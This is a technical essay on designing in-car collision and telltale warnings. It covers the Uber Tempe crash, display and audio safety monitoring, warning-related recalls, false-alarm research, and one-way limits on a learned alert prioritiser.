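On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
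|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; system registers an emergency |
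| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had no recorded faults and detected her in good time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, 4.4 seconds passed between the first detection and the emergency. A monitor that waited for the emergency trigger would have had nothing to enforce during that time.

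The system then waited another second. Uber called this *action suppression*, a fixed period after an emergency began in which the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced it because a false alarm could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when the period began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second and was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian when the alert sounded.

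Engineers had deliberately written the rule that caused this delay. The alert would have met the formula's deadline if D had been set to one second. Setting D to 250 milliseconds would have brought the alert forward to about one second before impact, still too late for most drivers to brake. The operator had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, and looked up only at about that moment. The late trigger therefore mattered more to the warning than the suppression did.

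The changing classifications also affect step 2 of the algorithm. If the monitor started a separate timer for each tracked object, a detector that relabelled the same person every 200 milliseconds would restart the timer each time, and it would never reach a 250-millisecond limit. The monitor should therefore use one timer for each type of warning and keep it running while any object triggers that warning.

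The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands that arrived together. Competing braking commands pose the same kind of problem as two warnings competing for one loudspeaker, and the companies dealt with it here by switching off the Volvo's own system.

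Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h, compared with about 63 km/h in the real crash. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

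The warning alone could have helped, but not if the operator had needed the full 2.5 seconds to react. An operator who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have had one second and about 20 metres left to brake. Tempe police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g there, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have slowed to roughly 22 km/h by the time it reached the pedestrian's position, and she might no longer have been there.

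When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the action suppression and kept the Volvo system active at all times. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to define when each system takes priority. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster or busier roads.

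### When the data are poor

Uber's software waited when it was uncertain about a hazard. PortGuard-AIS (2026), a monitor for ship traffic, is similarly cautious and weakens its alerts when its data are poor. This can be sensible for ships if the person who receives the alert has several minutes to check another source or call the vessel. A weak alert still prompts a check, while a strong one based on a faulty position report would waste attention.

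A driver three seconds from a collision has no time to look again. Bad data also tend to come when drivers most need help, such as in spray, glare and darkness. Even if spray cuts the estimated probability of a hazard to 4 per cent, the driver should get the warning at full strength, because 4 per cent is still above the illustrative 1 per cent threshold from the earlier calculation.

Uncertainty can justify triggering a protected warning earlier. If the measured gap is 45 metres, give or take 10, and is closing at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is between 2.3 and 3.7 seconds. With a 3-second threshold, a rule that uses the lower figure warns immediately, while one that uses the upper figure waits and may warn too late.

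Using the lower figure throughout an hour of rain could produce so many false alarms that the driver starts ignoring them. The maker can limit how far uncertainty moves the trigger, and test that limit on recordings of bad weather. When the data are too poor for any useful warning, the monitor should light a telltale showing that collision warning is unavailable. Playing the tone more quietly would not indicate this, and the driver might not hear it in an emergency.

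Weakening an alert makes more sense when it is not on the protected list. For example, if snow covers a parking sensor, the car can replace the urgent beeping with a soft chime and an amber icon, because a driver moving at walking pace can stop and look.

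## Getting the warning to the screen and the loudspeaker

The driver may get no warning even when the monitor requests one correctly and on time. In the opening example, the monitor requests the red crash symbol and the tone three seconds before impact. If the program that draws the instrument panel has crashed, the screen may be blank or frozen on its last picture, with a plausible speed and no symbol. An incoming-call banner may also cover the symbol. The tone may not play if a setting has muted its channel or another sound is already using the loudspeaker.

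All these faults can occur in a car without a learned prioritiser. A prioritiser adds new ways to cause some of them, since it may place the banner or set the volume.

### From brake fault to lit symbol

In older cars, the brake-failure telltale was a bulb behind a coloured symbol, and closing a circuit lit it. With a digital panel, the same telltale depends on five steps:

1. A brake computer detects low fluid and sends a "brake fault" signal over the car's network.
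2. A graphics program reads the signal and draws the symbol.
3. Software combines the symbol with the speedometer, map and other drawings into one picture in memory, the *frame buffer*.
4. A display controller reads the frame buffer, typically 60 times a second, and sends the picture to the screen.
5. The screen sets its pixels, and a backlight makes them visible.

Steps 2 and 3 often run on a large operating system such as Linux or Android. Proving that so much code meets an ASIL is very hard, so engineers use the large system to draw the panel and a much smaller program to check the telltales or draw them.

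ELISA, a Linux Foundation project for using Linux in safety-critical products, took this problem as its main automotive example. Suzuki and Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source project for in-car software, had introduced it. ELISA's *Telltale Safety Analysis* separates the telltales from the rest of the panel, which it treats as having no safety role. Two components, a "checking control" and a "safety manager", verify that the telltales appear correctly on the screen.

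According to the analysis, the dashboard manager, which supplies the checking control with its data, may also be safety-relevant. If the dashboard manager loses the brake-fault signal, the graphics program draws no symbol, and the check still passes because its data doesn't include the fault. The checking control is safer if it reads the signal directly from the car's network.

The checker can also crash, so the system described by ELISA (2022) includes an external watchdog, which triggers a fallback when the program it supervises stops sending regular messages. *SafetyGuard* (Duraisamy, 2026) presents a software watchdog for Linux that works this way and lets each application define its own safe state. In a demonstration by ELISA (2024), the panel displays "DANGER" as its safe state. Testers can use ELISA's *wg-automotive-safety-app* to trigger the safe state or corrupt the incoming signals.

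This demonstration runs in an emulator, and a manufacturer would have to build and certify its own version. The Automotive Grade Linux (AGL) project gives ASIL B as the typical safety level for telltales. However, its base platform does not provide functional safety, because that depends on the final design.

### Checking the pixels

A program can check a telltale with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the pixels in the rectangle where the symbol belongs. It stores the number for a correctly drawn symbol and compares it with the number for each new frame. Engineers use codes that depend on the order of the pixels as well as their brightness, because a scrambled symbol could pass if the program only added up the brightness values. Pixels of 0, 50 and 200, for example, add up to 250 in any order. With a 32-bit code, a random wrong picture has about one chance in four billion of producing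 the right number.

A checksum can also be too strict. If the symbol has a transparent background and the map moves behind it, the checksum changes even though the driver can still see the symbol. Designers can put the symbol on a plain opaque background or compare only the symbol's own pixels.

Google's published design allows the second method. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Display Safety*, Android draws everything on the panel except the safety and regulatory elements. A separate program called the *high availability renderer* draws those, and a safety monitor checks that they have appeared. Google describes the renderer as a quality-management (QM) process and intends the monitor to meet ASIL B, a split similar to the one described earlier.

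The Android Open Source Project's *Safety design toolchain* describes how a maker prepares the check. An engineer lists each vehicle signal with its symbol, and a tool draws every symbol and stores its image and position. In Google's sample, the seat-belt symbol occupies 38 by 47 pixels near the lower left corner of a 1,920 by 720 screen. A safety engineer then reviews and approves screenshots. The approval file contains a digital fingerprint of the reviewed document, so later changes to that document can be detected.

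While the car is in use, the monitor compares the screen with the stored images. It can detect a missing symbol or one that is lit when there is no fault. The method suits the crash symbol in the US rule because that symbol is steady. A flashing symbol would need a stored image for each moment. The sample's ten signals include the brakes and airbag but not a collision warning, so a manufacturer would have to add one.

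Google's reference monitor only logs an error when it detects a mismatch and does not alert the driver. It also has no ASIL certification. A manufacturer has to add a reaction, such as lighting a separate lamp, and certify the result.

The check also does not cover the screen itself. The monitor inspects a copy of the screen buffer, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Get started with Display Safety*, so it covers steps 2 and 3. If the video cable breaks or the backlight fails, the driver sees a dark panel even though the buffer is correct. To detect those faults, the screen's electronics can calculate a checksum from the picture they receive and measure the current through the backlight.

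### When the drawing program stops

Android sends the renderer regular *heartbeat* messages to show that its part of the panel is running. If they stop, the renderer covers Android's areas with opaque placeholders. A placeholder is better than a frozen speed reading because the driver can tell that something is wrong.

A heartbeat proves only that the part of the program sending it is still running. If a separate part draws the screen and stalls, the panel freezes while the heartbeats continue. The program should therefore send each heartbeat only after it finishes drawing a new frame.

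The timeout also determines how quickly the renderer reacts when Android crashes. Suppose Android sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and the renderer reacts after three are missing. If Android crashes just after sending one, the renderer reacts 300 milliseconds later. That is soon enough for a brake telltale, which stays lit for the rest of the journey, but too late for a crash symbol with the 250-millisecond deadline used earlier. Reacting after one missing heartbeat would be faster, but a brief peak in processor load could then blank a working panel. The renderer should draw the crash symbol itself, so that the symbol does not depend on Android.

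According to the Android Open Source Project's *DriverUI*, Google's design runs the renderer and the safety monitor in the same virtual machine, so one crash can stop both. A maker would need to address this weakness. An external watchdog like ELISA's would detect such a crash.

The renderer also accepts requests from Android to change colours, language and the variant of a graphic. These requests keep the two halves of the panel in the same style, but a prioritiser running on Android might use them to turn the crash symbol grey. The monitor should detect the difference from the stored image, but by then the driver has missed part of the warning. The renderer should refuse such requests when they apply to protected warnings.

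Another approach is to supervise the operating system rather than only the pictures it displays. *Beyond the OS* (Trefz, 2025) presents a design from the automotive software company Elektrobit, with collision warning at ASIL B as the example. Ordinary and safety applications run on separate copies of Linux, and a safety monitor supervises the operating system. One safety requirement is to tell the driver when the system is not working correctly or else bring the vehicle to a safe state. Supervising the operating system helps keep the warning program running correctly, but checking the final picture is still useful because another program may cover the warning symbol.

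### Mixing chimes outside Android

Android's car version manages music, navigation and calls, but the Android Open Source Project states that Android is not directly responsible for chimes and warnings with strict timing requirements. Sounds such as the seat-belt chime come from outside Android, either from software below its interface to the audio hardware or from separate hardware. An external mixer combines them with Android's sound, and the carmaker must ensure that the driver can hear the safety-critical ones.

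The mixer can lower other sounds, which engineers call *ducking*, or send them to different loudspeakers. In notes from COVESA, an industry alliance for vehicle software, the mixer does this without notifying Android. COVESA's *Android and System Level Audio* describes labels for each sound's source and type, which the mixer uses to set volume and priority. If Android supplies the labels, a faulty program could label a ringtone as a safety warning. For protected warnings, the mixer should instead prioritise a fixed input that Android cannot use.

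Android has its own system for sharing the loudspeakers, called *audio focus*. An app requests focus before it plays a sound and should pause or become quieter when it loses focus. The Android Open Source Project's *Audio focus* explains that an app could ignore this and continue playing loudly. Android 15 introduced a fade that the system enforces. The external mixer should still turn down other audio itself, so that hearing the warning doesn't depend on an app's behaviour or the Android version.

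Audio focus requests can also fail. Pleos' *Audio Focus Development Guide*, written for Hyundai Motor Group's in-car platform, lists safety alerts among the sounds that may compete for focus and describes a policy that lets the system reject a new request. Rejecting a ringtone is harmless, but a protected warning should not depend on Android granting it focus.

### When the voice assistant is speaking

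Suppose the cabin noise is 68 decibels and a voice assistant is speaking at 78 when the collision warning begins. Under the US rule, the tone must reach at least 83 decibels, and the car must mute the assistant or reduce its voice to 73.

Decibels don't add like ordinary numbers. To combine two sounds of L₁ and L₂ decibels, engineers convert them to power, add the powers and convert back:

L = 10 × log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

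| Treatment of the assistant | Noise and voice together | Tone above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps speaking at 78 dB | 78.4 dB | 4.6 dB |
| Ducked to 73 dB | 74.2 dB | 8.8 dB |
| Muted | 68 dB | 15 dB |

Muting gives the tone a much clearer margin than ducking, but it cuts out a second or two of speech. These totals leave out pitch, which also affects masking, so the maker should test the tone against recordings of the actual voice.

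The mixer should mute the assistant first, then request audio focus from Android without waiting for a reply. The request lets the assistant pause. Otherwise it would keep talking while muted, and the driver might hear only the end of an instruction, such as "then turn left". After the warning, the assistant can repeat the whole sentence if it is still useful.

The protected warning should be a stored tone rather than speech from the assistant, because a tone can start at once. Software would have to generate the speech first, and even "car stopped ahead" takes about a second to say. The assistant can add an explanation later.

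### A chime player's delays

Chimes can still be delayed after they are moved out of Android. The Android Open Source Project's *Audio chimes* describes a player in the separate renderer that ranks sounds by fixed priority. When a more important chime arrives, it must wait for the sound card to finish playing the data it has already received. In Google's example, this can be between 3,072 and 6,144 audio samples, which take 64 to 128 milliseconds to play at 48,000 samples a second. The longer delay uses more than half of the 250-millisecond limit. Google notes that a production system would need a smaller buffer.

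A chime that is fading out keeps top priority until it ends, though a new chime can be marked as urgent enough to interrupt it. A chime without a stated priority gets the lowest one, and when the queue is full, the player discards the lowest-priority sound. If an engineer forgets to set a priority for the collision tone, the player could discard that tone first.

Another program may also block the audio device. The player checks for this only when software schedules a new chime, and reports an error if chimes are already waiting and the device has accepted no data for a second. If the queue is empty, the first collision tone after such a fault could therefore fail to play without triggering an error. Google leaves safety monitoring of the audio to a separate effort.

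A monitor can check that the warning reaches the loudspeaker by measuring the electric current through it. If the expected signal has not appeared within 200 milliseconds, the monitor switches to a backup sounder. The monitor has to look for the warning tone's pitch and pulses, because music also produces a current. A cabin microphone could check the loudness as well, although road noise and passengers' voices make its readings harder to interpret.

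### Four recalls

Carmakers have recalled millions of vehicles because warnings did not reach people in the required form. The four recalls below were for ordinary software faults, not AI faults.

| Recall | Vehicles | Cause | Remedy | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Boombox, 2022 | 594,894 | Owners could play other sounds through the pedestrian-warning loudspeaker while the car was in motion | Over-the-air update that blocks the function in those conditions | A test for other sounds on that loudspeaker whenever the law requires the warning |
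| Tesla warning text, 2024 | 2,193,869 | Letters on brake and parking indicators were too small | Over-the-air update with larger letters | Measuring the letters on the actual screen |
| Toyota and Lexus panels, 2025 | 591,377 | Software wore out a memory device | Software update, with a new panel for some plug-in hybrids | Counting memory writes during testing |
| Nissan Kicks panels, 2026 | 51,598 | A software error disrupted communication inside the panel at a cold start | Software update at a dealer | A watchdog that checks communication at start-up |

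The pedestrian warning in the Boombox case is for people outside the car, who may not hear an electric car approaching. Tesla first recalled 578,607 vehicles to disable Boombox in Drive, Neutral and Reverse (NHTSA, 2022). That recall did not cover Summon, which moves the car without anyone driving it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-235* (2022) records a second recall that extended the fix to Summon. A rule disabling Boombox whenever the law required the pedestrian sound would have covered Summon from the start.

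Checking only for current would have missed the Boombox fault because the loudspeaker was producing sound. It would have caught a later Tesla fault, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-153*, in which software muted the pedestrian warning.

Comparing pixels would not have caught the small text either. If the approved design has letters that are too small, the stored image has the same error and matches the screen every time. US brake standards require letters at least 3.2 mm high. A letter 20 pixels high measures 3 mm on a screen with pixels 0.15 mm apart, which fails, but 4 mm on a screen with pixels 0.2 mm apart, which passes. So the maker has to repeat the measurement for each screen.

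NHTSA found the fault during a routine audit of a 2023 Model Y, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-051* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V-051* (2025) shows that 40,726 vehicles still lacked the update about a year after the recall.

In the Toyota and Lexus vehicles, the software kept writing unnecessary data to a memory device that tolerates only a limited number of writes. For example, a device that tolerates 100,000 writes would last about 27 years at 10 writes a day, but less than three years at 100. Counting the writes would expose this problem, which a short road test would miss. Once the memory failed, the 12.3-inch panel stayed blank when the driver started the car. A watchdog that depended on the same memory could fail with it, so the watchdog needs to be outside the panel.

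After a cold start, the panels in Nissan's recalled SUVs could show a partial image, a blue screen or nothing, Fox Business' *Nissan recalls over 51K SUVs after software defect* reports. Auto123's *Nissan recalls 51,000 Kicks SUVs in U.S. over screen glitch* traces the fault to an error flag that sent the software into a continuous loop. A watchdog could have restarted the panel and, if that failed, moved the telltales to another screen.

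Similar symptoms can have other causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V047* describes Hyundai panels that could reboot because of electrical noise in a power-management chip, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V184* (2026) attributes blank panels in Volvo trucks to defective parts. A check of the screen's output can detect a blank panel without identifying the cause.

### Presented but not noticed

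Toyota initially decided that its blank panels posed no unreasonable safety risk, because the centre screen repeated the vast majority of the telltales. It planned a customer-satisfaction campaign, then changed this to a safety recall after feedback from NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V595* (2025) states that a driver could still miss a brake or tyre-pressure indicator by not noticing the copy on the centre screen.

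Checking the screen's pixels or the loudspeaker's current can help confirm that the car gave a warning, but not that the driver noticed or understood it. The crash symbol may match its stored image while the driver is looking over his shoulder. He may mistake a tone with the right pitch and loudness for a passenger's phone. A cabin camera could record his eyes turning towards the symbol, but not whether he understood it.

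## False alarms, driver response and what the AI may adjust

A driver may hear a collision warning, understand it and still do nothing because the last ten were false. A bypass path cannot prevent this, because it delivers every warning the detector triggers, true or false. Drivers will therefore believe a protected warning only if it is true often enough.

### Why most alerts can be false

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains why most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it is sensitive and rarely sounds in harmless situations. The *base rate* of real collisions, meaning how often drivers face one, is very low, so the detector has far more opportunities to give a false alert than a correct one.

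Suppose a detector classifies 100,000 traffic situations, of which one in 1,000 is a real hazard. It catches 99 per cent of the hazards (its hit rate) and gives an alert in 1 per cent of the harmless situations (its false-alarm rate). The 100 hazards produce 99 true alerts, and the 99,900 harmless situations produce 999 false ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or 9 per cent, are true.

With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

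h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

The next table applies this formula to four illustrative detectors.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 999 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every hazard barely changes the share of alerts that are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level raises that share from 9 to 50 per cent, even if the detector then misses a few more hazards.

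False alarm rates on real roads depend on the system. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a US field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with collision warning engaged. They got about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 120 warnings, 54 of them false. Few people come close to a crash 66 times a year, so many of the other warnings would probably be correct but unnecessary.

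If the collision warning is protected, the prioritiser cannot reduce that number. The maker has to do it earlier in the chain, by improving the detector or changing the trigger threshold.

### False alarms and nuisance alerts in the simulator

False alarms and nuisance alerts both interrupt the driver needlessly, but they affect trust differently. Lees and Lee, who call nuisance alerts "unnecessary alarms", tested this with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. Over 27 minutes at 35 mph, each driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car straightening up, and five emergencies.

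One group drove without warnings. An "accurate" group got a warning only in the five emergencies. A "nuisance" group got those warnings plus an alert at each harmless event. A "false-alarm" group got 12 extra alerts too, but each came 100 metres before or after a harmless event, where the driver could see no reason for it.

| | Accurate group | Nuisance group | False-alarm group |
|---|---|---|---|
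| Share of alerts that signalled an emergency | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| How often drivers braked at an extra alert | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed at an extra alert | – | 12 km/h | under 1 km/h |
| Trust in the system, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The difference in braking arose partly because the nuisance group had something to brake for, so the later emergencies are better evidence. In the four that developed gradually, drivers in the nuisance group braked more often than any other group, including the accurate group. Drivers in the false-alarm group slowed down less than those two groups and swerved more often. In the fifth emergency, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of system made no significant difference.

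Lees and Lee argue that a nuisance alert helps the driver understand how the system works. A driver alerted when a van edges into the lane can see the cause and expect the same alert next time, whereas an alert on an empty road has no visible cause to learn from.

This counts against using a learned model to remove nuisance alerts from a protected warning. If the model shows the alert for one van but suppresses it for the next, for reasons the driver cannot see, the warning becomes harder to predict. Lees and Lee include useful alerts that seem inconsistent to drivers in their classification, and suggest that drivers may ignore such alerts.

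These results need some caution because the experiment's alert rate, 17 in 27 minutes, was roughly a hundred times the rate in the field test. The experiment also provides little evidence about annoyance that builds up over months. The harm from false alarms was also limited. Among drivers distracted by a touchscreen task, those with the false-alarm system still lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner in the gradual emergencies than those with no system.

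Drivers can also take false alarms too seriously. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) reports a Ford-funded simulator study of 40 drivers. They responded correctly 86 per cent of the time when three in four alerts were true, but 58 per cent of the time when one in four was true.

Most of the drivers' errors were reactions to false alarms, which they should have ignored. Drivers ignored 98 per cent of false alarms from the reliable system but only 61 per cent from the unreliable one. They responded to the rest by braking or steering hard, which could cause a crash in dense traffic. The simulator did not penalise this, so drivers may have reacted as a precaution. Cummings and colleagues conclude that drivers may be better off without a system that gives many false alarms.

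*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on unreliable automation, reports that people may keep relying on a system even when its reliability falls below about 75 per cent and they would do better to ignore its advice. A driver with a low opinion of a warning system may therefore still rely on it.

A warning for a real hazard can also come at the wrong time. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, randomly divided 36 drivers into two groups and tested them at a simulated roundabout. Warnings came slightly off their designed times in one group and further off in the other. Trust rose over time with the small errors and fell with the large ones, which also made driving less safe. The study is relevant to a prioritiser that can change a warning's timing, although it did not examine false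 alarms or nuisance alerts.

### Which warnings drivers switch off

In the United States, the best evidence on drivers switching off warnings comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its researchers check the settings of cars brought to dealers for servicing. In an early study of 184 Hondas, only a third had lane-departure warning switched on, while all but one had forward-collision warning on, as reported in The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017).

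The institute then repeated the exercise with more makes. The 2016 figures below are from The Day, and the 2023 figures are from Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*.

| System | Switched on, 2016 | Switched on, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 93% |
| Lane-departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
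| Blind-spot monitoring | 99% | Not measured |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 97% | Not measured |
| Speed warning, at least visual | Not measured | 70% |
| Speed warning with sound | Not measured | 14% |

Drivers evidently turn off some warnings more than others. In 2016, nearly half the cars had lane-departure warning switched off, but very few had front crash prevention off. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lane-departure alerts being much more common in normal driving.

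Most of those are nuisance alerts. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, and the car correctly warns them that they have crossed a line. ITS International's *Most Honda owners turn lane departure warning says IIHS* notes that drivers may take such alerts for false alarms. An alert triggered by an old lane marking at roadworks is closer to an actual false alarm, because the car has not left its lane.

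Between 2016 and 2023, carmakers redesigned lane departure systems so that more of them steer the car back as well as warning the driver, and many vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping. Beeps seem to annoy people more than vibration does, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of drivers switching the alerts off.

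That may be slightly generous, because Mazda and Volvo, which both had high rates of use, each made up about a third of the 2023 sample. Use also rose at Ford and Honda, however. Systems that drivers controlled through a menu were 15 per cent more likely to be on than those with a button. Putting the switch in a menu may keep a warning on without making drivers more willing to heed it, and settings recorded at a dealership do not measure how drivers respond on the road.

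The 14 per cent figure for audible speed warnings also needs careful interpretation. The manual for one 2017 Mazda lists the warning's factory setting as "off", so many of these drivers may never have switched it on.

### When drivers ignore a correct alert

Professional drivers can ignore a system even if they cannot switch it off. For *Building AI and Human Capital for Road Safety*, Dedhia, Tomar and colleagues interviewed about 32 bus drivers in Hyderabad, India, where 100 buses had a camera-based collision-warning system.

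The drivers described many nuisance alerts. At red lights, they stop close behind the vehicle in front because another vehicle would take any gap they left, and this triggers the buzzer. Vehicles that cut in ahead of the bus also trigger it. One driver admitted that he and others sometimes ignored alerts because they could not slow down and still keep to the timetable. Others credited the system with preventing accidents, including one with a pedestrian and one with a cow.

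These interviews are from research in progress, so they cannot show how common the behaviour is. But they give another reason why an ignored alert is poor training data. A model that learned from these drivers would give fewer collision alerts on the routes with the tightest timetables, where pressure on the driver makes the hazard worse.

The system's operators also rank drivers by their number of alerts and give small gifts to those who do well. A prioritiser that suppressed alerts would lower every driver's count without making the buses safer.

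### What the prioritiser may change

A learned prioritiser can still make warnings more effective, provided it never makes a protected warning later or less noticeable than the fixed rules would. Four kinds of adjustment meet this condition.

The simplest adjustment is to delay less important messages. Fixed rules already mute the phone while the collision tone sounds, but the prioritiser can act before any emergency, for example by holding a service reminder until the car has left a busy junction. The driver then has fewer sounds to deal with when a warning comes. However, the model may hold a message too long. A message about a slow puncture can wait until the car has left the junction, but the driver needs it before the journey ends. Each type of message therefore needs a maximum holding time that the model cannot extend.

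The evidence that this makes drivers heed more serious warnings is indirect. If irritation spread easily from one alert to another, the drivers who switched off lane-departure warning in 2016 should have switched off more of the other systems, and few did. But Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were almost twice as likely to have speed warnings on. Irritation may have spread between the two, or some drivers may like assistance more than others.

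The law also limits which alerts the model can hold back. The EU requires lane-departure warnings and speed assistance, which are therefore protected. Drivers find these alerts among the most annoying, so a prioritiser can reduce annoyance less in the EU than in the United States, where speed warnings are optional equipment.

The prioritiser can also merge duplicates. If the navigation system and a roadside transmitter both report the same queue two kilometres ahead, the driver needs only one message. Cummings and colleagues' experiment suggests that drivers respond about as well when different alerts share a sound. Half of the drivers heard one alarm for all four hazards, and half heard a different sound for each. Both groups responded in 1.08 seconds on average and were correct 72 per cent of the time.

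But the experiment presented one hazard at a time, 30 to 45 seconds apart, so we cannot tell from it what happens when a model wrongly treats two hazards as one and merges their alerts. A driver who gets a single alert for a stopped car and a motorcycle alongside may swerve to avoid the car and hit the motorcycle. The model should therefore merge only unprotected messages and leave any duplicates of a protected warning to the monitor's fixed rules.

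### Adding a channel

A third option is to add another warning channel, so that when children are shouting in the back, the prioritiser could add seat vibration to the collision tone and red symbol. The model may request the vibration but may not remove the tone, so if it wrongly classifies the cabin as quiet, the driver still gets the standard warning.

Drivers seem to like vibration. Cox and colleagues cite a large field study in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep for lane-departure warnings by nine to one. But those drivers chose vibration instead of sound, and for a less urgent warning. The result suggests that drivers find vibration acceptable, but it does not show that adding vibration to a collision tone makes them brake sooner.

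The extra channel could also mislead drivers. If the seat vibrates in nine collision warnings out of ten, the driver may take the one without vibration less seriously. A maker can avoid this by adding vibration to every collision warning under a fixed rule, instead of letting the model control it. That is probably the better design wherever the car has the hardware.

A model might also use a prediction of the driver's response. Zhang (2023), in *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors*, describes a model that predicts whether a driver will stop or go when a warning appears at a roundabout. Its positive predictions were right 95.56 per cent of the time, and it found 97.73 per cent of the positive cases.

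If such a model predicts that the driver will not stop, the car could add vibration. A prediction that the driver will stop is no reason to withhold the warning, however accurate the model is, because the model predicts how drivers respond to a warning.

### Warning a distracted driver earlier

The fourth adjustment, an earlier warning for a distracted driver, has the clearest benefit. Earlier research found that the touchscreen task later used in Lees and Lee's experiment delayed drivers' response to a braking car by 0.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 11 metres in that time. In the earlier example, the warning triggers at 4 seconds to collision, so a driver who reacts 0.4 seconds late needs it at 4.4 seconds to have the same room to stop.

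The trigger belongs to the protected warning, so the model must be able to move it in one direction only. Let T₀ be the fixed trigger time and x the extra time that the model requests, both in seconds. With a maximum of one extra second, the monitor uses

T = T₀ + min(1, max(0, x)).

If T₀ is 4 seconds and the model requests an extra 0.4, the warning triggers at 4.4 seconds. A request of −2, which would delay the warning, leaves it at 4 seconds, and a faulty request of 30 raises it only to 5 seconds. If the model wrongly judges the driver to be attentive, the warning still comes at the standard time.

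This works only if T₀ is adequate without the model. A maker might cut T₀ to 3 seconds to reduce false alarms for attentive drivers, and rely on the model to add a second for distracted ones. If the camera then mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, perhaps because he is wearing sunglasses, he would get the warning a second later than before. The formula would still hold, so the safety team has to justify T₀ separately.

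Simulator evidence supports warning early. Ergoweb, an ergonomics training site, summarises research at Loughborough University that compared early, medium and late collision warnings. At 30 mph, the early warning brought the most timely response, and drivers trusted the late one least. The research compared fixed timings, so it does not show that drivers accept a warning whose timing changes with their behaviour.

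Changing the timing could reduce trust, since drivers in the 2026 roundabout study trusted warnings less when the timing varied widely. Those variations were errors. A car that warns distracted drivers earlier does so on purpose, but the driver may not be able to tell the difference. Two settings, one for attentive and one for distracted drivers, would be easier to explain than a continuously changing threshold. US DOT (2025), which summarises a simulator study of an adaptive warning system, recommends giving drivers more time to learn what its warnings mean.

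An earlier trigger also produces more false alarms for drivers whom the model classifies as inattentive. If the system misclassified a driver's normal posture as distraction from the camera images, that driver would keep getting early warnings. The maker should limit how often the earlier setting can apply and investigate cars that reach the limit.

A car could also adapt to states other than distraction. *Building Driver's Trust in Lane Change Assistance Systems* describes an assistant that estimates how uncertain the driver is about changing lanes and adapts its information to that estimate. The same one-way limit would suit this assistant. It could offer more help to a hesitant driver, but a confident driver would still get the protected warning about an occupied lane.

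Carmakers have a commercial reason to fit the cameras that such adaptation needs, because Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, has included driver monitoring in its scores since 2023. A rating does not change the legal minimum, so a carmaker cannot use it to justify a later or weaker warning for a driver who appears attentive.

### The case for filtering protected warnings

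All four adjustments leave every false collision alarm in place. A critic could argue that this puts the purity of the design ahead of the driver's safety, because a warning saves nobody if the driver has switched it off or stopped listening. A learned filter that kept more drivers listening could save lives overall, even if it sometimes suppressed a needed warning.

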